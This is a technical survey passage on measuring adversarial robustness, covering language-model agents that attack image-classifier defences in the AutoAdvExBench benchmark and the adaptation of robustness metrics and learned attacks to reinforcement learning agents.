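The original evaluations of most of these defences were already known to be wrong, so the experiment shows that the indicators detect known mistakes. It's less clear how often they raise false alarms. They correctly raised none for an undefended network and one adversarially trained network. But the test with no perturbation limit failed on some images for all six of the other robust models that Pintor and colleagues examined. They call those evaluations unreliable, which seems too strong because a search can fail at an enormous budget and still work well at 8/255. Five of the six models are on RobustBench, where few models have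 turned out to be much weaker than AutoAttack suggested. Failing the test is a good reason to try another loss, but it doesn't show that the published accuracy is wrong.

*Auto-ART* includes an automatic check for masked gradients. In its trials, 92% of the models it flagged did have masked gradients. That figure does not account for any models with masked gradients that the check missed.

### Can this work be automated?

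Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. This is a good argument against relying on a fixed program, but a weaker one against using a language-model agent, which can read a defence's code and write an attack for it.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for such agents. It contains 51 implementations of published defences, taken from the researchers' own code or later versions by others, and 24 more that two researchers rewrote as clear teaching exercises. The agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and must return perturbed images within the budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the perturbed images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

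This threshold makes scoring easy but doesn't match the usual idea of breaking a defence. An attack that lowers a defence's robust accuracy from a claimed 70% to 50% refutes the claim, but it wouldn't count as a break if clean accuracy was 90%. Conversely, a defence with 80% clean accuracy that correctly reports 35% under attack would count as broken by ordinary PGD.

In the preprint of March 2025, the agent worked in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code, got 31 of the 51 defences to run on a single image in the required form. It failed on the other 20 before it needed any gradients, often because the code processed images in awkward ways. It obtained gradients for 22 defences, made a single-step attack work on 13 and an iterative one on 11. Some failures did involve gradients. In one case, the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient that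 was just the sum of the pixels. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version didn't have. The runs cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

Results had improved by the conference version in July 2025:

| Agent | Version | Teaching exercises broken | Real implementations broken |
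|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | July 2025 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | July 2025 | 87% | 37% |

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, stress the gap between the two columns. Sonnet 3.5 was almost as good as Opus 4 on the exercises but less than half as good on real code, so exercises are a poor guide to practical ability. Published attacks exist for some of the defences, and a model that had seen them could have found the task easier. But giving the agent the attack paper didn't help much in the preprint's tests.

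These figures are now well over a year old, and coding agents have become much stronger since. The project's public table of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so there are no published scores for today's models. Many of the failures in 2025 came from old libraries and untidy code, and better agents should help a lot with both.

In more recent work on attacking language models, *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote new white-box attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods under a fixed compute budget. They did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to start from. Designing a better general attack is a different task from breaking an unfamiliar image defence, but the result suggests that at least some of the work can be automated. An evaluator could reasonably let an agent make the first attempts on a new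 defence and then run the checks on the results. If the agent fails, an expert still needs to attack the defence.

### Comparing scores that come from different attacks

According to Carlini and colleagues, defences tested with different attacks should each be scored by the lowest accuracy that anyone has obtained within the defence's threat model. Each score is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, whichever attack produced it. If a paper reports 99% and a later attack lowers accuracy to 80%, everyone should then use 80%, because the first figure was wrong. RobustBench's column for the best known accuracy follows the same rule. Combining the attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does, also avoids the unhelpful conclusion that defence A is better against attack X and defence B against attack Y.

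The objection is still partly right, because the bounds aren't equally tight and many defences have faced only their inventors' own attacks. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that ten papers proposed defences for every one that re-examined them. A new defence may therefore rank above an older one only because nobody else has attacked it yet. Reporting the date of each score and the attacks behind it helps readers judge whether this is the case. Releasing the code and trained weights also makes it easier for others to test a defence. Carlini and colleagues recall that re-implementing the ICLR 2018 defences took five times as long as attacking them.

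## Translating the measurements to a reinforcement learning agent

A classifier handles each image separately, so a mistake on one image has no effect on the next. A reinforcement learning agent makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the situations it meets later. One wrong action can therefore ruin a task, while many other changes in behaviour may do no harm. Norms and gradient attacks can still be used to test such an agent, but accuracy no longer measures the damage.

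### Decision processes, policies and returns

A sequential task is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in a state s and the agent chooses an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward R(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions. In the Atari game Pong, for example, the state includes the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles, the actions move the agent's paddle, and the reward is 1 for each point won and −1 for each point lost.

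A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes these probabilities or picks the action directly, often from an observation such as a camera image rather than from the full state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy. Each value depends on the values of the states that may come next, through the Bellman equation:

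V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

### A task with one fork

Suppose a delivery robot has a ten-step task and earns a reward of 1 for each step on the correct route. At nine of the steps, it can choose between two equivalent actions, such as passing a post on the left or on the right. At step six, the route forks, and a sign shows the correct branch. If the robot takes the wrong branch, it earns no reward from that step on.

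| Attack | Share of actions changed | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10 |
| Swaps the equivalent actions at nine steps | 90% | 10 |
| Changes only the action at the fork | 10% | 5 |

The attack that changes nine actions does not reduce the return, while the attack that changes one action halves it. The rate of changed actions is the closest equivalent of a classifier's error rate, but here it ranks the two attacks in the wrong order.

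The rate fails because it gives every step the same weight. The right weight for a changed action is V(s) − Q(s, a), the return lost by taking action a once and then going back to the normal policy. This is 0 at nine of the robot's steps and 5 at the fork. The expected loss from an attack is the sum of these amounts over the attacked episode, discounted like the rewards. In practice an evaluator has only a network's estimates of V and Q, so running the attacked episodes and adding up the rewards is more reliable.

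The percentage loss also depends on how the evaluator calculates the return. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot's return falls from 6.51 to 4.10, a loss of 37% instead of 50%. If the task also paid the robot 1 per step for staying switched on, the undiscounted return would fall from 20 to 15, a loss of 25%, although the robot's behaviour would be the same. Percentages make no sense when returns are negative, so evaluators should report the returns themselves and say whether they are discounted.

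### An adversary that falsifies observations

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines a state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which an adversary ν shows the agent a false state ν(s) in place of the true state s. The false state must come from a permitted set B(s), usually all states within ℓ∞ distance ε of s. The agent acts on the false state, but the environment continues from the true one. In one of the paper's examples, a car with a slightly wrong position reading plans a route that would be safe from that position and drives into a wall.

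The worst-case value Ṽ(s) is the lowest expected return that any such adversary can force on a given policy. It satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)].

The policy now receives the false state ŝ, and the adversary picks the ŝ that does the most harm over the rest of the episode. If the process is small and its probabilities are known, an evaluator can start from any guess for Ṽ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed agent, finding the best adversary means solving a Markov decision process. The adversary's actions are the false states, and its rewards are the agent's rewards with the sign reversed, so reinforcement learning can train the adversary as well.

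Their smallest example has three states and two actions. The agent earns a reward of 1 by choosing action 2 in the first state or action 1 in either of the other two. The adversary may show the agent any of the three states. The discount factor is 0.99, so earning 1 at every step gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

| Policy | Return without attack | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| The best action in each state | 100 | 0 |
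| A random action in each state | 50 | 50 |
| Always action 1 | 0 from the first state, 100 from the others | The same |

A random policy's return does not drop under attack because the policy ignores its observations, much like a classifier that predicts the same class for every image. A small drop in return therefore doesn't prove that an agent is good, and evaluators need to report the return with and without the attack.

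The example also shows that the best policy under attack may depend on where the agent starts. To guarantee earning 100 from the second state, the agent must choose action 1 whatever it sees, but this earns nothing in the first state. No policy is best from all three states. The ranking of two agents can therefore change if the evaluator changes the starting states, even with the same attack and budget.

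Zhang and colleagues prove a bound that connects the loss in return to changes in single actions. For any policy, the largest loss from any starting state is at most

2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · (largest absolute reward) · D,

where D is the largest change that a permitted false state can make to the policy's action probabilities. D is measured by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 if they have no action in common. The bound justifies their defence, which penalises changes in the action probabilities during training.

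The bound is almost useless as a measurement, though. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no agent can lose more than 100. The factor in front of D is 19,802, so the bound falls below 100 only if D is under about 0.005. For a deterministic agent, D is 0 if no action can change, and the bound then guarantees no loss. Otherwise D is 1, and the bound is too large to rule out any possible loss.

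### What carries over from the classifier metrics

The following table goes through the measurements for classifiers and gives the nearest equivalent for an agent.

| For a classifier | For an agent | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Norm and budget for one input | The same for each observation, plus the number of steps the attacker may change | Carries over, with an addition |
| Correct label | None; the agent's own action without attack can stand in for it | No counterpart |
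| Clean accuracy | Average return without attack | Redefined |
| Robust accuracy | Lowest average return an attacker can force within the budget | Redefined |
| Attack success rate | Return lost, or share of episodes that end in a stated failure | Redefined |
| Union accuracy over several attacks | Lowest average return under any of the attacks | Only in part |
| Robustness curve | Return plotted against the budget | Carries over, at a higher cost |
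| Smallest adversarial distance | Smallest budget that brings the return below a stated level | Redefined |
| Certified prediction | Certified action, or a certified minimum return | Redefined |
| Corruption error | Average return with noisy sensors or altered physics | Redefined |
| Flip rate between video frames | Rate of changed actions | Carries over, but says little about the return |
| Neuron coverage and sensitivity | The same formulas, applied to observations | Carries over, with the same weaknesses |
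| Visibility of the change | Image similarity for cameras, realistic sensor error for other readings | Only in part |
| Fixed test set | Shared starting states and random seeds | Only in part |

The missing label affects the attacks as well as the scores. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) restates both main kinds of attack without a label. A fixed-budget attack makes the policy's action probabilities differ as much as possible from those on the clean observation. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change to the observation that makes them differ by more than a threshold. Both versions treat the agent's normal action as the right one. That is often reasonable for a well-trained agent, but a changed action can be harmless, as it was at nine of the robot's steps, or an improvement.

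A budget needs more detail for an agent than for a classifier, because an attacker may perturb every observation or only a few well-chosen ones, and ε does not specify which. The same ε can also mean very different things in different tasks. Zhang and colleagues normalised the readings in their tests on simulated robots, and allowed a change of 0.05 for one walking robot but 1.5 for a robot arm. For Atari games they allowed 1/255 on every frame, an eighth of the standard CIFAR-10 budget. This lowered an undefended agent's average score in Pong from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst.

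Robustness curves take more work for an agent because a minimum-norm attack no longer gives the whole curve in one run. The smallest change that alters an action doesn't show how much return the agent loses by taking that action, so the evaluator has to run complete episodes at each budget. As with image attacks, if the measured return rises with the budget by more than chance allows, the attack is at fault.

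The nearest equivalent of AutoAttack's union accuracy is the lowest average return under any one attack, which Zhang and colleagues report. Taking the worst result for each episode would be unfair in a random environment, because some episodes go badly by chance. But the lowest average may still overstate the agent's robustness, since a real attacker could switch methods during an episode.

Certificates for single actions need careful interpretation for the same reason as the rate of changed actions. Zhang and colleagues report an action certification rate, the share of actions in an episode that provably stay the same under any perturbation within the budget. One of their defended agents has a rate of 0% in all four Atari games, yet it still scores the full 21 points in Pong under a ten-step PGD attack. We can't tell from the certification rate whether the proof is too loose, the changed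 actions are harmless, or the attack is too weak.

A high rate of certified actions can also come with a low guaranteed return. If the environment and the agent are deterministic and no reward is negative, certified actions guarantee only the reward collected before the first uncertified action, because after that the agent may be in states that nobody has checked. With 90% of its actions certified, the robot has a guaranteed return of 5 if its one uncertified action is at the fork, but 0 if it is at step one.

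The metrics that describe neurons are the easiest of Guo and colleagues' 23 to transfer to agents, since they need no labels, but applying them to agents makes them no more informative. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) adds to the evidence against coverage by showing that retraining on inputs that raised it improved models no more than retraining on inputs that left it unchanged. An agent's coverage may rise simply because an attack has pushed the agent into unfamiliar states.

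Neuron sensitivity has a related problem, because the clean input and its perturbed version have to come from the same state. The agent may be in a very different state at step 50 of an attacked episode than at step 50 of a normal one, so an evaluator who compares the two learns little about how the network handles a small change.

### What an attacker can change

Attacks can target more than the agent's observations. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) sorts attacks by whether they change the agent's observations, its actions or the dynamics, which are the rules by which actions lead to new states. Its practical examples are malware that alters camera images, a flaw in a wireless link that lets someone change the signals sent to a motor, and a different road surface or a shifted weight on a robot, which changes the physics. Schott and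 colleagues' survey divides the changes to the dynamics further, and other work adds starting states and other agents as targets. The budgets in the table are suggestions.

| What changes | Example for a self-driving car | A possible budget |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The position reading is wrong | Distance from the true reading |
| Action | The car steers at a slightly different angle from the one chosen | Size of the error in the angle |
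| State before the action takes effect | Nearby cars move after the agent has decided to change lanes | Distance the cars move |
| Transition | Nearby cars change speed during the manoeuvre | Range of speeds |
| State after the action | Nearby cars move before the agent's next decision | Distance the cars move |
| Starting state | Obstacles stand in different places when the trip begins | Number of obstacles moved |
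| Other agents | Another driver acts so as to confuse the car | The actions open to that driver |

The third and fifth rows differ in what the agent knows. If the cars move just before the lane change takes effect, the agent has based its decision on outdated information. If they move afterwards, it sees the new positions and can respond.

A false observation can affect the future only by changing the agent's action, while a change in the dynamics can affect it directly. Suppose an attacker takes over the delivery robot's motors and steers the robot down the wrong branch. The return falls from 10 to 5, although the policy chose the correct action at the fork. An evaluator who looked only at the policy's outputs would find nothing wrong up to and including the fork.

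The two kinds of attack also have confusingly similar names. As *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) points out, "robust reinforcement learning" often refers to robust Markov decision processes, in which the worst permitted transition probabilities apply and the agent sees the true state. Good results in that setting do not show whether an agent is robust to false observations.

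The budget for an attack on an agent's starting state can be a number of allowed changes rather than a norm. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) tested agents in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve soup. Before the game began, the attacker could make up to three changes, each of which put an onion or a dish on an empty counter or onions in an empty pot. The changed kitchen had to be one that could also arise in normal play.

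In one kitchen, the average score of ordinary agents fell from 320.6 to 46.9 with random changes and to 10.8 with chosen ones. A defence designed for small ℓp changes to observations helped very little, scoring 202.2 with no changes, 40.4 with random changes and 14.7 with chosen ones. Its training covered changes of at most 1/255, and an extra onion probably alters the input by far more. Wang and Liu's own defence scored 209.3 with random changes, so the changed kitchens were still usable and most of the ordinary agents' loss came from the agents themselves.

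When several agents share an environment, an attacker may control one of them. In work by Gleave and colleagues, the attacker plays an opponent whose actions produce observations that mislead the victim. An attack can also target one member of a team. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) first trained a harmful policy for one member of a StarCraft II team, then perturbed that member's observations so that it would follow the policy. Attacking this one agent was enough to control the team's reward.

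Researchers disagree on whether rewards belong on the list. Schott and colleagues leave them out because an agent uses the reward function only during training. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) includes them. Its framework, MARLSafe, tests teams of agents for robustness to changes in states, actions and rewards, and many leading algorithms did badly on all three in StarCraft battles. Both choices make sense, because false rewards test the training algorithm, while changes to states and actions can also test a trained agent.

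### Separate measures of resilience and robustness

In *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) define two measures of how well an agent withstands an attacker who can disturb only a few steps of an episode. Both use adversarial regret, which is the return without attack minus the return under attack. Resilience is the smallest number of disturbances that causes the maximum regret. Robustness is the largest regret that a given number of disturbances can cause, so a lower figure is better.

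They measure sensitivity to changed dynamics separately from errors in reading the observations by assuming an attacker who always succeeds in making the agent take the action with the lowest estimated value. They trained such an attacker against three CartPole agents, which use the common training algorithms DQN, PPO2 and A2C. CartPole is a simple task where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. The agent gets 1 point per step until the pole tips too far, the cart moves too far or the score reaches 500.

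| Agent | Disturbances used for maximum regret | Points lost | Points lost with at most five disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 6.95 | 491.15 | 462.5 |
| PPO2 | 7.72 | 490.47 | 268.2 |
| A2C | 8.71 | 488.16 | 224 |

The two measures rank the agents in the same order, but the resilience scores hardly differ. A loss of about 491 points out of 500 means that the episode ended after roughly nine steps, and the attacker controlled about seven of them. The resilience score therefore mostly measures how quickly a pole can fall over. The limit of five disturbances leaves the agent some chance to recover, and the differences between agents become much larger. Resilience would be more useful with a lower target, such as the number of disturbances needed to halve the return.

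Behzadan and Hsu also found that most of the disturbances came in the first steps of an episode and took this as evidence against an earlier claim that attacks work best near the end. But the attacked episodes lasted only about 9 to 12 steps, so the disturbances could hardly have come later.

The resilience scores may overestimate or underestimate what a real attacker would need. They would be too high if the trained attacker missed a more efficient strategy, and too low if a real attacker couldn't force every action. The experiment seems to test only one agent per algorithm, so the ranking applies to the three agents tested rather than to the algorithms that produced them.

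### Attacks that make the task unsolvable

Image budgets have to be small enough for the correct label to stay valid. Similarly, attacks on an agent must leave its task possible. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a narrow bridge. If an attacker removes all useful information while the agent is crossing, the agent cannot learn to cross, however long it trains. On open ground the same attack might do little harm, because many nearby positions lead to similar outcomes. A single budget for the whole episode can therefore be too large on the bridge and too small elsewhere.

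When an attack makes a task impossible, every agent scores badly, so a low score reflects the task rather than the agent's robustness. For example, suppose the correct branch at the delivery robot's fork varies at random and the attacker controls what the robot sees on the sign.

| What the sign shows | Return of the normal robot | Best return of a robot that knows the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The correct branch | 10 | 10 |
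| Always the wrong branch | 5 | 10 |
| A random branch | 7.5 | 7.5 |

A sign that always shows the wrong branch does the most damage to the normal robot, but a robot that knew about the attack could still solve the task by doing the opposite of what the sign shows. A random sign does less damage, but no robot could do better than the normal one does.

Schott and colleagues limit the attacker according to what remains achievable. For each state s and action a, they compare three returns. Q_clean is the best possible return without attack, Q_worst is the best possible return against the strongest permitted attacker, and Q_attack is the best return of a policy adapted to the attack in question. An attack is α-reward-preserving if

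Q_attack ≥ Q_worst + α (Q_clean − Q_worst)

for every state and action. A value of α = 1 means that the attack leaves the best achievable return untouched, and α = 0 allows any attack within the budget.

At the fork, Q_clean is 10 and Q_worst is 7.5, counted from the start of the task. With α = 0.6, the attack must leave at least 7.5 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 9 achievable. If the sign is wrong in a fraction q of episodes, with q below one half, the best policy is to follow it and earn 10 − 5q on average. The attacker may therefore show the wrong branch at random in up to 20% of episodes. The definition also permits a sign that is always wrong, because a robot that knew about the attack would lose nothing. An agent that has never met the attack can't know this, so "solvable" here doesn't mean that a failure is the agent's fault.

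Nobody knows the best possible policies for a large task, so the practical version uses a slowly updated copy of the agent instead. An ordinary gradient attack supplies the direction of the perturbation. A separate network estimates the return for each of 40 perturbation sizes in the current state, and the attacker finds the largest size that keeps the estimated return above the limit. During training, the attacker draws the actual size at random, with a 1% chance of exceeding that maximum. Schott and colleagues say that earlier ways to restrain an attacker, such as penalising large perturbations or slowing down changes in the physics, don't adapt to the agent's current situation.

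They tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with perturbations of its observations measured in ℓ2. They trained an agent normally for 20 million steps, then under attack for another 30 million. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 produced agents that did well at all the perturbation sizes tested, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained at one fixed perturbation size did well mainly at that size. Training at random sizes gave broader robustness, but the agent trained with α = 0.6 had higher returns both with and without attacks. In tests with other attacks, some agents trained for a particular size were slightly better at that size.

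The evidence covers one environment, three training runs per setting and attacks on observations only. Attacks on the dynamics appear in the paper only in a small grid world with known probabilities. There, an agent planning against the worst case never reached the goal, while one planning with α = 0.3 did.

An agent may fail to learn under attack even when the task is still solvable. When Zhang and colleagues trained an agent for Hopper, a one-legged robot, with attacks at every step, its return without attack was 6.1, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training. But one of their defended agents reached 3,704 without attack and 1,224 under the strongest of their five attacks, at the same attack budget. This suggests that the task was probably still solvable and that the training method had failed.

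Schott and colleagues use reward-preserving attacks to train agents, then test the trained agents with ordinary attacks of fixed size. Using reward-preserving attacks to compare agents would be unfair, because the strength of these attacks depends on a copy of the agent under test, so a fragile agent could face milder attacks than a robust one.

Comparing the agent with a specialist, as Dai and colleagues do for classifiers, is a fairer way to allow for the difficulty of the task. The evaluator trains a second agent, the specialist, against the attack and measures both agents under the same conditions. Suppose an attack cuts the original agent's return from 3,000 to 1,000. If the specialist reaches 2,800, the task is still solvable and the original agent is fragile. If the specialist reaches only 1,100, the attack may have made the task nearly impossible, or the specialist may have trained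 badly, as the Hopper agent did.

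## Finding attacks strong enough to test an agent

The average return under an attack is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, so an agent can look robust because the attack was weak. Unlike attacks on classifiers, attacks on agents can also be weak because they maximise the damage at each step rather than over the whole episode.

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction of three corridors, and an attacker can make it take any of them by falsifying its observations.

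| Corridor | Return if the attack stops there | Lowest return if the attack continues |
|---|---|---|
| Usual route | 10 | 10 |
| Blocked | 7 | 7 |
| Beside a staircase | 9 | 0 |

An attacker who considers only the next action compares the returns in the middle column and picks the blocked corridor, for a return of 7. A better attacker sends the robot past the staircase, then falsifies its position again so that the robot falls. The short-sighted attacker chooses badly because it relies on Q(s, a), the usual value of an action, which is the expected return if the agent acts normally afterwards. To plan an attack, it needs the values of actions under continued attack, which the state-adversarial model defines. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call short-sighted attacks myopic and prove that the four main types can miss the strongest adversary.

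### From single steps to whole episodes

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used FGSM on agents that play Atari games. Their attack treats the agent's preferred action as the correct label and makes that action less likely. It needs the policy's gradients but no training, and it does not control which action the agent takes instead. Later per-step attacks push the agent towards the action with the lowest estimated value or, in the case of the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, change its action probabilities as much as possible.

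The timed attack in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) perturbs an observation only if the gap between the agent's highest and lowest action probabilities exceeds a threshold. An agent with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 has little preference, so changing its action probably does little harm, whereas the choice probably matters at 0.99 and 0.01. The timed attack did as much damage as attacking every step, with about a quarter as many perturbations. Using fewer perturbations makes it harder to detect, but not stronger than the best attack on every step. The paper also describes an attack that predicts future states and lures the agent towards a chosen one, which is an early form of planning.

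Robust SARSA, from Zhang and colleagues' work on the state-adversarial model, first learns how much each action is worth to the victim. The attacker watches ordinary episodes and trains a value network Q to reduce

[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]²,

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. An extra penalty keeps Q from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, which makes its gradients more useful. The attacker then searches for a false observation ŝ that gives Q(s, π(ŝ)) the lowest value. The policy receives the false observation, while Q receives the true state. Robust SARSA takes later rewards into account, but it still assumes normal behaviour after the next action, so it would send the robot to the blocked corridor.

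SA-RL, from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, removes this assumption by training an adversary on whole attacked episodes. The adversary's reward is the negative of the victim's, in line with the state-adversarial model. Its network takes the true state as input and outputs a change to it, which the attack code clips to the permitted budget.

Attacks can differ greatly in strength. An undefended agent for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, scored 7,117 without attack, 489 under the Robust SARSA attack and −660 under SA-RL, which made it run backwards.

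A fragile neural network isn't the only cause of such failures. In a small grid example from the same paper, the agent stores its policy in a table, and the adversary can report any neighbouring cell as the agent's position. The agent normally reaches its goal, but it repeatedly hits a trap under the learned adversary. A policy that also used past observations recovered nearly the full reward.

SA-RL becomes difficult when observations are images, because the adversary must learn a change for each of the 7,056 values in an 84 × 84 Atari frame. Sun and colleagues' method, PA-AD, divides the work between two components. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, chooses a target action for the victim. An "actor", which needs no training, uses gradients to find a perturbation that makes the victim take that action, as in a targeted attack on a classifier. In an Atari game, the director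 therefore chooses among at most 18 actions. For robots with continuous actions, the actor brings the victim's action as close as possible to the director's target.

| Attack | What it trains first | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step gradient attack | Nothing | The policy's gradients |
| Timed attack | Nothing | The policy's gradients and action probabilities |
| Robust SARSA | A value network | The policy's gradients, and rewards from ordinary episodes |
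| SA-RL | An adversary | The true states, and rewards from attacked episodes |
| PA-AD | A director | The same as SA-RL, plus the policy's gradients |

SA-RL and PA-AD can both find the strongest adversary in theory. The proof for PA-AD assumes a perfect director and an actor that always finds the best perturbation. In practice, either may fall well short.

### How learned adversaries fail silently

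If a learned adversary is poorly trained, the victim's return stays high, as it would if the victim were robust. Sun and colleagues attacked undefended agents trained with the common DQN algorithm, and gave SA-RL and PA-AD the same number of training steps. The table shows average scores, with attack budgets in 8-bit pixel levels.

| Game | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Huang's per-step attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
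|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.05 | 21 | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | 0.26 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 94 | 19 |
| RoadRunner | 0.13 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.08 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |

SA-RL did about as little damage as random noise. An evaluator who relied on it would have called these agents robust, even though a 2017 attack that needs no training did serious harm.

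The budgets are unrealistically small for an attacker who alters stored images, because rounding to whole levels would erase the changes. The attacker would have to change the numbers after the software had converted the image. But undefended DQN agents also fail badly when the budget is a full level, so the conclusion that they are vulnerable doesn't depend on the smaller budgets.

Silent failures also occur in tasks with few inputs. The SA-RL paper tested 28 agents, using 30 settings of Robust SARSA and between 100 and 200 learned adversaries for each agent. Robust SARSA did more damage than the best learned adversary on five of the agents. For example, it reduced one defended HalfCheetah agent's reward to 2,170, while SA-RL reduced it only to 2,709. An optimal adversary could never do less damage than Robust SARSA, apart from chance variation between episodes, which is why the paper puts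 "optimal" in quotation marks.

Per-step attacks can mislead in the same way. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) concluded that HalfCheetah is naturally robust to budgets up to 0.075, because an undefended agent still scored 5,179 under MAD, down from 5,566. But in Sun and colleagues' tests at a budget of 0.15, an undefended agent scored 1,836 under MAD and −660 under the strongest attack. The claim about 0.075 therefore needs testing with a learned adversary.

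An evaluator should compare a learned adversary with random noise and a gradient attack that needs no training, all at the same budget. If the learned adversary does less damage than either, its training has failed. Beating both is only a minimum requirement, since a half-trained adversary may also do so.

Sun and colleagues highlight the average return over several attacks instead of the lowest, and this choice can change which agent ranks higher. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, SA-PPO has a higher average return over five attacks than ATLA-PPO (3,259 versus 3,178). ATLA-PPO is slightly better in the worst case, with a lowest return of 1,224 versus 1,042.

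### A test with 2,328 attackers

Learned attacks depend heavily on settings such as learning rates, so the obvious remedy is to train many of them. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, did this on an unusually large scale in September 2026. They tested eight training methods on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, which has one leg. Three of the methods already existed:

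- SA-Reg is Zhang and colleagues' penalty on changes in the action probabilities.
- RADIAL, from Oikarinen and colleagues, computes the training loss as if good actions had their lowest possible probability under attack and bad actions their highest.
- WocaR-RL estimates the value of each action under continued attack and favours actions whose worst case is good.

Two more methods add SA-Reg to RADIAL and to WocaR-RL. The other three, called RaC, treat robustness as a constraint and adjust the weight of the penalty during training.

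Each combination of method and robot faced 2,328 attackers: 1,296 from PA-AD, 600 from SA-RL and 432 from Robust SARSA. The paper's lists of settings give 776 configurations, each trained with three random seeds, although the paper describes each attacker as a different configuration. Every attacker played 1,000 episodes. A full sweep took 1,382 CPU-hours, and all 24 sweeps took 33,168, nearly four years on a single processor. These totals exclude training the agents and choosing which ones to report.

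The table gives the return without attack, followed by the lowest return under any attack. The budgets are the usual 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 → 4,670 | 2,782 → 1,157 | 4,434 → 1,603 |
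| RADIAL | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| RADIAL with SA-Reg | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |

On Walker2d, WocaR-RL used alone has the highest return without attack and the lowest under attack. Adding SA-Reg lowers its return by 1,603 points in normal conditions and raises it by 4,259 in the worst case. On Hopper, no method retains more than 57% of its return under attack.

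The −89 for WocaR-RL doesn't measure the method as published, which already included a penalty similar to SA-Reg. Andam and colleagues also trained all the agents themselves, and retraining can change the result a lot. Their SA-Reg agent for Walker2d fell to 401, while the SA-PPO agent in Sun and colleagues' tests, which uses the same kind of penalty, fell to 1,042. Andam and colleagues kept agents with good normal returns, discarded those that did badly against 40 Robust SARSA attackers, ran the full sweep on the rest and reported the best one. The table therefore shows what a method can achieve with good settings and some luck, whereas the SA-RL paper trained 21 agents per method and reported the median one.

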